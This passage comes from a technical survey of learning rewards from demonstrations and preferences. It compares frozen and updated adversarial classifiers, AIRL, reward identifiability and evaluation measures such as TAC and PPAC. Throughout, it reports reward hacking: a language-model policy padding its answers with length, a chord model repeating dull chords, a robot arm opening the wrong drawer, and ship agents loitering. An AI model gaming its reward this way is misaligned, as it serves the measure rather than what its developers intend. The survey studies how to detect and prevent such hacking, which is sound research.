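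Without length, the frozen classifier did about as well as the updated one from either starting point. The differences of 0.9 and 1.4 points are well within the margin of error. This is good evidence for the view that a better fixed classifier can be enough, because removing one bad input did as much for the win rate as updating did. (Wiliński and colleagues judged the two sets of features in separate batches, so the fair comparisons are within each row.)

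The choice between these remedies depends on whether the designer can identify the bad input in advance. Length is an obvious candidate, since a model can add words without improving an answer, and a designer could have noticed it by reading PARED's weights before training. But Chi and colleagues' classifier reads the whole answer, so it has no separate length input to delete. Removing length also prevents the designer from rewarding answers of the right length. Updating the classifier suppressed the exploit without anyone having to diagnose it.

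Wiliński and colleagues also trained models on another fixed reward, the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, without a classifier. Starting from the cloned Qwen model, this reward gave a win rate of 73.8%, below both the 79.0% from cloning alone and the updated classifier's 85.8%. With a Gemma model, it gave 75.9%, above the updated classifier's 61.8%.

### High accuracy and a modest benefit

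A frozen classifier can also select answers without training the policy. Wiliński and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish GPT-5.1's demonstrations from answers by GPT-OSS-20B, an open model. On held-out data, the AUC was 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children. The researchers then had GPT-OSS-20B write 16 answers to each new prompt and compared the answer the classifier scored highest with another chosen at random. The highest-scoring answer won only 58.2% of the comparisons that had a winner. For adults, it won 54.1%, which could be chance.

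One reason is that the classifier learned to distinguish GPT-5.1's answers from GPT-OSS-20B's, whereas selection requires it to distinguish between answers by the same model. Those answers were also quite similar, which left little to gain from choosing well. Another test suggests the classifier relied partly on which model wrote an answer. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with the instructions used for the demonstrations and one with neutral instructions, the AUC was 0.676, compared with 0.875 when different models wrote them. As in Tien and colleagues' robot tasks, a good score on held-out data was a poor guide to how useful the reward would be.

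### How far the language-model results go

Updating the classifier prevented a collapse in both language-model experiments, but the evidence is narrow. Both experiments involved the same exploit, so they don't show how well updating handles subtler ones. Wiliński and colleagues compared frozen and updated classifiers with only one model and one set of demonstrations. Their margins of error account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs. The quality scores also come from a language model, which may be biased towards certain styles and lengths.

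Both experiments used only a weak penalty for moving away from a reference model, and the reported results don't show whether a stronger one would have prevented the long answers. A stronger penalty might have fixed the problem with less compute than updating the classifier, but it would also have limited how much the student could improve.

Interaction was also unusually easy because the policy only had to write text. Reinforcement learning required those answers anyway, so collecting fresh negatives took little extra work. A robot could break its gripper before the classifier learned to penalise the behaviour, whereas an answer of 1,480 tokens only wastes a reader's time.

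### Adding an updated classifier to fixed rewards

In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play chords along with a live melody without seeing the upcoming notes, and had people judge some of the results. Fixed learned rewards scored how well the chords fitted the melody, and hand-written rules penalised faults such as long silences. The model exploited the fixed rewards by repeating a few simple chords that fitted well but were dull.

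Wu and colleagues then added a classifier that learned to distinguish the policy's chord sequences from those in a collection of songs. On test melodies, this raised a measure of chord diversity from 20.8 to 26.6, close to the 27.9 of the real songs. The chords also fitted the melody slightly better. The gain in diversity held on average across three training runs and with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm. Twelve experienced musicians rated the new system higher than an earlier one for speed of adaptation and for their sense of control, though the two systems also differed in other ways.

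The experiment compared training with and without the extra classifier, so a frozen classifier of realistic chords might have helped too. The classifier was in fact frozen most of the time. After a warm-up period, it trained only when its recent rewards to the policy rose above a threshold, which meant that the policy was starting to exploit it. The policy received 1,000 updates and the classifier 67, only 27 of them after the warm-up. Occasional updates when the policy starts to exploit the classifier may therefore be enough.

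An updated classifier didn't prevent every exploit, though. When Wu and colleagues removed the hand-written penalties, the policy learned to produce sequences that didn't follow the format for chords. One possible reason is that the classifier's reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative. A sequence that the classifier labels as fake gets almost no reward from it, but no penalty either, so the policy can still get a high total reward if the fixed rewards for that sequence are high.

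### Robots and simulated control

A search found no matched comparisons of frozen and updated classifiers in robotics or control from 2025 and 2026. Some recent work uses a frozen reward. *PAKT* (2026) trained a classifier on about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images per task, then kept it frozen throughout reinforcement learning. To collect the images, a person steered a robot and held down a button whenever the task was complete. The negatives deliberately included near misses, such as a part pushed only halfway into its slot. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) describes a reward for natural movement that comes from a diffusion model trained in advance on reference motions.

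Other results show how much depends on which fixed reward is used. *Dream2Reward* (2026) compared two learned rewards on simulated tasks, using the same reinforcement-learning algorithm and five runs for each. On a task that involved closing a microwave door, the saved policies ranked in the top fifth by the paper's own reward all succeeded, while those ranked in the top fifth by the other reward had a success rate of 0.5%.

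*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested a frozen reward model as a baseline in environments where the observed reward can be exploited. Freezing was enough when the early data captured the true reward, but otherwise the policy could exploit errors in the frozen model. In the most severe case, one run out of ten, the predicted return rose far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed. The effect on average performance was small and not statistically significant. Updating the model on the observed rewards would have been no better, because the model would have learned the bonus that the exploit earned. Updating corrects a learned reward only if the new labels don't reward the exploit. Adversarial imitation avoids this particular problem because it labels everything the policy does as negative.

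The closest robotic evidence on frozen rewards is *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet using Robometer, a frozen reward model that scores camera images against an instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the arm opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. A policy trained on the simulator's own measure of success improved by 13.9 points, with almost no change in wrong-drawer failures. On a physical arm, the rate of wrong-drawer failures was 8.3% before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the simulator's measure.

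On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer was hardly better than guessing at telling successes from wrong-drawer failures, with an AUC of 0.539. It looked more accurate when all failures were included, with an AUC of 0.850, because most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise.

A formula explains why both outcomes became more common. If training maximises the reward r minus a KL penalty with weight β, the best policy is

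$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where y is an attempt at the task and π₀ is the starting policy. The starting policy succeeded 17.2% of the time, opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time and failed in other ways in the remaining 68.7%. Suppose these outcomes earn rewards of 0.6, 0.55 and 0.1, and β is 0.5. The formula then gives 31% successes, 23% wrong drawers and 46% other failures. The wrong drawer earns less than success, but it becomes more common because it earns far more than the failures it replaces. Someone who monitored only the success rate would see steady improvement.

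This calculation needs only the starting policy's attempts, so a developer can check a fixed reward before training. Luo, Xu and colleagues used the same reasoning to predict which of three arrangements of blocks would lead an arm to stack the wrong block. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't increase in the other two. But the check can't reveal an exploit like state C if the starting policy never visits it.

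The researchers also repaired the reward without updating it during training. They re-rendered the images from each attempt with every object the instruction didn't mention in its original place, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. Success then rose by 14.1 points, and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9. This worked because the researchers knew what was wrong and had a simulator that could redraw the scene.

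A classifier that kept training on demonstrations and the arm's latest attempts might have learned to reject the wrong drawer without that diagnosis, as long as no demonstration opened that drawer. Luo, Xu and colleagues didn't test this. Each of their main training runs used 5,040 simulated attempts, and with a physical arm, someone or something would have to close the drawers after each attempt.

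## Whether an updated reward matches the intended objective

Even if updating the classifier removes every exploit and the policy does exactly what the demonstrator did, the reward that produced this policy may not match what the demonstrator wanted.

This is harmless if a developer needs only the policy. McKinney and colleagues point out that the developer can then keep the policy and discard the reward, although they would call that learning a policy, not learning a reward. The difference matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward with a stronger algorithm, another robot or a changed environment.

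### One behaviour, two rewards

Suppose a robot starts at S and has to reach a goal G on the far side of a wall. The wall has a left gap L and a right gap R. An episode lasts two moves, and the robot can also wait. During the demonstrations something blocks the right gap, so the demonstrator goes from S to L to G. Two candidate rewards explain this equally well:

| | Moving into L | Moving into G |
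|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The demonstrated route earns 1 under both rewards, and nothing else the robot could do earns as much. Then someone rearranges the wall so that L is a dead end and the way to G leads through R. Under Reward 1, the robot goes through R and earns 1. Under Reward 2, that route earns only 0.2, so the robot goes into the dead end at L and earns 0.8.

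Reward 2 comes from a general recipe called *potential-based shaping*, which adds a term to the reward for each move:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here s′ is the next state and Φ is any function of the state. With γ at 1, Φ(L) at 0.8 and Φ at 0 elsewhere, the formula turns Reward 1 into Reward 2 along the demonstrated route. Shaping that follows the formula everywhere never changes the best policy, because the robot loses the 0.8 when it leaves L or the episode ends. But a learned reward that has attached 0.8 to L and 0.2 to G keeps those numbers when the wall moves, so the robot can then leave L without losing the 0.8.

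More demonstrations in the same maze don't help identify the intended reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several rewards can fit the data equally well, even with unlimited demonstrations or comparisons. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of assumptions about how demonstrators behave, a learned reward can't be guaranteed to have the right optimal policies once the environment's dynamics change. Changing only the discount factor γ causes the same problem, because shaping terms built for one value of γ don't cancel under another.

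### What stored data can establish

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, work out how much a fixed dataset can settle. They don't try to pick a single reward. Instead they study the *feasible set*, which contains every reward under which the demonstrator's policy π_E earns the highest possible return:

$$\mathcal{R} = \big\{\, r : J(\pi_E, r) = \max_\pi J(\pi, r) \,\big\}$$

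Earlier work required the demonstrator to be optimal in every state, including states the demonstrator never reaches. This definition drops that requirement, which an offline dataset could meet only by covering every state. Checking whether a reward belongs to the set still requires knowing where the actions the demonstrator did not take would have led.

Suppose the arm is holding a block above the slot, and the demonstrator lowers it and earns 1. A candidate reward gives 0.3 for pushing the block sideways first, but no stored episode includes such a push. If the push makes insertion impossible, it earns only 0.3, so lowering the block is still the best choice. If the arm can push the block and then insert it, it earns 1.3, and the candidate reward doesn't explain why the demonstrator didn't push. Even an unlimited number of episodes without a push wouldn't show whether the block can still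 be inserted after one.

So Lazzati and colleagues replace the feasible set with two others. The inner set contains the rewards that explain the demonstrations however the untried actions turn out, and the outer set contains those that explain them for at least one way the untried actions might turn out. The true feasible set lies between the two, and they prove that no tighter bounds are learnable from the same data. Their algorithm PIRLO also allows for sampling error. It can take a candidate reward and report, with high confidence, that it is compatible with the demonstrations, that it is incompatible, or that the data can't decide. They tried it on highway-driving data with some rewards a person can read. (The algorithm needs a finite list of states and actions, so it doesn't apply directly to camera images.)

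They also prove a limit on learning from demonstrations alone. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, every reward in the inner set gives that action at least as much *immediate* reward as any alternative. Such a reward can't express accepting less reward now for more later, which makes it little better than behaviour cloning. A second dataset containing other actions removes the restriction where it shows that those actions lead to different states. This is a good argument for unlabelled data like ORIL's, apart from their use as negatives, because clumsy episodes show what happens when the arm does something else.

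Interaction can fill in all the missing consequences, such as what happens when the arm pushes the block. But this only makes the inner and outer sets equal to the feasible set, which still contains both maze rewards and the reward that is zero everywhere.

### The classifier after perfect imitation

Adversarial imitation has a further difficulty. When the policy visits every state as often as the demonstrator does, the ideal score is

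$$D^*(s) = \frac{p_E(s)}{p_E(s) + p_E(s)} = \frac{1}{2}$$

in every state that either of them visits, and it remains undefined elsewhere. In the three-state example, a perfect imitator spends 90% of its time in A (the goal) and 10% in B (wandering). Both now score 0.5. A new policy trained on this final classifier would have no reason to prefer reaching the goal to wandering, and C could have any score again.

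Keeping old negatives reduces this effect. If half the negatives still come from the original unlabelled data, which are 10% A and 90% B, the full set of negatives is half A and half B. The ideal scores are then 0.64 for A and 0.17 for B, so A still ranks above B. A stays ahead because of the original data, though, and different data would give different scores.

A score near 0.5 is therefore ambiguous. The updated PARED classifier ended with an AUC of 0.54, which could mean either that the policy had learned to imitate the demonstrations well or that eight features were too few to distinguish its behaviour from them.

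### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, change the form of the classifier so that a usable reward is left over at the end. Their method, AIRL, runs the same loop as GAIL but builds the policy's own action probabilities into the score:

$$D(s,a,s') = \sigma\big(f(s,a,s') - \log \pi(a|s)\big)$$

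Here σ is the S-shaped function used earlier, and the network learns only f. When the policy matches the demonstrator, D is still 0.5 everywhere, but f must now equal log π_E(a|s). An action the demonstrator takes 90% of the time gets −0.11, and one taken 10% of the time gets −2.30, so f preserves the demonstrator's preference between them.

Unfortunately it is the wrong preference to reuse. It records which action was best in the training environment, such as "go left" in the maze. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

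$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\, h(s') - h(s)$$

The terms in h have the form of potential-based shaping, so they can absorb whatever is specific to the route. The developer discards h after training and keeps g, which depends only on the state. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, training reaches its optimum, and transitions link the states closely enough. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the last condition in terms of the transition matrix P. For discount factors near 1, the rank of P − I must be one less than the number of states. This rules out, for example, an environment split into parts with no transitions between them.

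Another important assumption is that the demonstrator is imperfect in a particular way, choosing better actions exponentially more often than worse ones. When the demonstrator is at L with one move left, moving into G is worth 1 more than waiting under Reward 1 and 0.2 more under Reward 2. The demonstrator should therefore move into G 73% of the time under Reward 1 and 55% of the time under Reward 2, which makes it possible to tell the two rewards apart. A demonstrator who always moves into G provides no such evidence, and real people's mistakes may follow some other pattern.

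Fu and colleagues learned a reward in one environment and trained a new policy on it in another. In a maze whose wall moved, much like the example above, only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. In another test, the researchers shrank and disabled the two front legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward turned the ant to face forwards and crawled on the hind legs, for a return of 130.3. GAIL's old policy, moved to the damaged body without retraining, scored −58.8. The AIRL reward clearly carried over, but the policy trained on it scored less than half the 315.5 achieved by training on the true reward.

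Restricting the reward to states can lower performance. On HalfCheetah, with no change of environment, the state-only version of AIRL scored 891.9 and the unrestricted version 1,839.8. This may be partly because the true reward includes a penalty for effort, which depends on the action.

### Keeping the reward informative

*Hybrid-AIRL* (Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, 2026) addresses the more practical problem that a classifier has little left to learn from once the policy is good. It adds a behaviour-cloning term to the policy's loss. This makes the policy resemble the demonstrator sooner, so the method also adds random noise to the actions given to the classifier, heavy for some examples in each batch and light for others. The classifier then still gets examples of bad actions late in training. Where true rewards exist for the demonstrations, another term can pull the learned reward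 towards them.

The hardest test of Hybrid-AIRL was two-player limit hold'em poker, using more than a million state-action pairs from online games between people. Agents trained on each finished reward played against an agent trained on the money won or lost. The agent trained on AIRL's reward lost 693 thousandths of a big blind (a fixed opening bet) per hand. The agent trained on Hybrid-AIRL's reward won 96 thousandths per hand, and professionals regard 50 as a sizeable margin. The poker version of Hybrid-AIRL used no true rewards.

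This makes the reward much more useful, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Hybrid-AIRL uses the form of f that depends on the action, without the split into g and h, and Silue and colleagues say that it has no guarantee of transfer. They also noticed that the amount of cloning that produced the best policy didn't always produce the best reward for training a new agent.

### Training a new policy on the finished reward

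So the policy's performance doesn't measure the quality of the reward. McKinney and colleagues measure that quality directly by training new agents from scratch on a frozen reward, which they call *relearning*. Their rewards came from simulated preferences, not from a classifier of demonstrations.

In the HalfCheetah tests described earlier, training the original agent for longer made the learned reward worse for training new agents. McKinney and colleagues learned ten rewards for each length of training and trained five new agents on each reward. They always used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, so longer training changed the behaviour in the clips but not their number. The clips ranged from bad to good after one million steps, but clustered where the true reward was high after eight million.

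An updated classifier could have the same problem. If its negatives come only from the latest policy, both its datasets contain competent behaviour near the end of training. Nobody seems to have repeated the HalfCheetah experiment with adversarial imitation, so this is a guess.

In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) ran relearning tests on rewards learned from demonstrations, using 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They divided the sea into hexagonal cells about seven kilometres wide, learned rewards from the ships' routes, froze those rewards and trained new agents on them to navigate.

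| Learned reward | Log-likelihood of held-out decisions | New agents reaching their destination |
|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | −1.90 | 8.9% |
| Linear in the features | −1.76 | 38.5%, falling to 17.5% |
| GAIL's classifier | −1.38 | 61.7% |
| AIRL, unrestricted | −1.49 | 59.1% |
| AIRL, state-only | −1.43 | 80.9% |
| Separate context for each ship, original code | −1.29 | 35.0% |

GAIL's classifier did well, although in theory its output should be flat. The theory assumes perfect imitation and a perfectly trained classifier, and real training stops well short of that. Agents exploited the linear reward, which was learned from real demonstrations. As training went on, they learned to loiter in high-scoring waters instead of sailing to port.

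The rewards also rank differently from column to column. The reward in the last row predicted the ships' decisions best, yet agents trained on it reached port only 35% of the time, with wide variation between runs. When Vaidheeswaran and colleagues used the rewards to generate whole routes, the linear reward gave the most realistic ones, while the unrestricted AIRL reward gave routes at least 12 times too long. Reaching port is also a narrow test, because a captain wants to avoid ice and save fuel as well. The agents trained on the unrestricted AIRL reward took less direct routes than the real ships.

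### Checks before deployment

A developer may be unable to train a new agent safely, and usually has no true reward to evaluate it with. Easier checks exist, but each misses some kinds of error.

The most common check is held-out accuracy, which gives the same weight to rejecting a success as to accepting a failure. *FOUNDER* (2025) argues that scoring bad behaviour as good is far more harmful to policy learning than overlooking some good behaviour. A classifier that rejects some successes has the same accuracy as one that accepts the same number of failures, but only the second rewards the policy for failing. Reading the classifier's weights can reveal that it relies on a bad input, as it could have with length in PARED, but only if the classifier is simple enough to read.

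In simulation, researchers can measure how far the learned reward is from the true one. Two such measures, EPIC and STARC, first try to remove shaping so that harmless differences don't count. They are research tools, since anyone who had the true reward would use it instead of a learned one. They also don't always predict what happens in training. In one of McKinney and colleagues' small gridworlds, the EPIC distance began to grow after 400,000 steps, but new agents trained on those rewards did as well as before.

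Another option is to compare how the learned reward ranks a set of trajectories with how the true reward or a person ranks them. The *trajectory alignment coefficient* (TAC) is 1 if the two rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), five methods of learning a reward from feedback had TAC scores from −0.01 to 0.88 across three control tasks, and the method that did best on two tasks came fourth on the other.

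*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) prefers the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) to training new policies, partly because training takes a lot of computation and partly because TAC uses all the trajectories, not just the highest-ranked ones. Using them all is also a weakness, because an optimiser seeks the top of the ranking, where one spurious state can ruin a policy while barely changing the coefficient. If no trajectory in the set visits that state, the coefficient doesn't change.

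Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, tried these measures on rewards that they had damaged on purpose. They also propose their own, PPAC, which needs only pairs of better and worse trajectories. It clones the worse behaviour, then shifts the clone step by step towards the better behaviour, which should give a series of policies in order of quality. The score is the correlation between that order and the order in which the learned reward puts the same policies. These are the results for HalfCheetah:

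| Reward under test | STARC, negated (0 is best) | TAC | PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| True reward plus shaping | −0.67 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for an irrelevant goal | −0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for an irrelevant goal | −0.81 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Random | −1.89 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

STARC rated harmless shaping as worse than a small but real fault. TAC gave a perfect score to a reward with a large irrelevant bonus, because that reward still ranked the better trajectories above the worse ones. PPAC ranked the rewards correctly, but it relies on a good estimate of the value of the expert's actions. Wang, Ou and colleagues also concede that a high score is evidence for a reward only within the range that the trajectories cover.

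Relearning is the only one of these checks that tests for errors outside the data. It takes a lot of computation, and Wang, Ou and colleagues object that unstable training can make a good reward look bad. A pass also holds only for the amount of optimisation used in the test. After the blood-glucose failure described earlier, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* recommends training any new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible, but it implies that the reward is safe only up to a point. Without a true reward, someone also still has to watch the new agent and judge its behaviour.

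### What more rollouts can't correct

More rollouts can correct an inflated score in any state that the policy reaches but the demonstrator doesn't. They can also show where untried actions lead, which settles some cases that PIRLO has to leave undecided. But rollouts in the original maze can't distinguish Reward 1 from Reward 2, because both rewards lead to the same behaviour there. For the same reason, rollouts can't show whether a habit that every demonstration shares is part of the task.

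A single new demonstration could distinguish between the candidate rewards in the maze. If someone moves the wall and the demonstrator goes through R, that choice is inconsistent with Reward 2. The demonstration has to come from a situation in which the candidate rewards predict different behaviour, so this one would be more informative than a hundred more from the old maze.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* also uses people's comparisons of behaviour. The method first trains a policy on a hand-written reward. People then compare that policy's episodes with those of a reference policy, and a network learns a correction to add to the reward. Training keeps the correction small for pairs that the original reward already ranks correctly. For the other pairs, it mostly lowers the rejected episode's reward and leaves the preferred episode's reward unchanged.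 The cycle then repeats with the corrected reward. Unlike the labels in adversarial imitation, these comparisons can favour behaviour that no demonstration contains, such as a quicker way to insert the block.

A randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as a good one, apparently because its episodes only need to cover enough different behaviour. However, when the starting reward was a random network, the method failed to reach near-optimal performance in a gridworld. The preferences were simulated from the true reward with some noise. Performance fell when the researchers doubled that noise, so that a pair previously labelled correctly 90% of the time was labelled correctly only 75% of the time.

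Real people make systematic errors. Someone judging Xu and Denil's lifting arm through the same camera as the reward network would also miss the gripper dropping the object, and might well prefer that episode.
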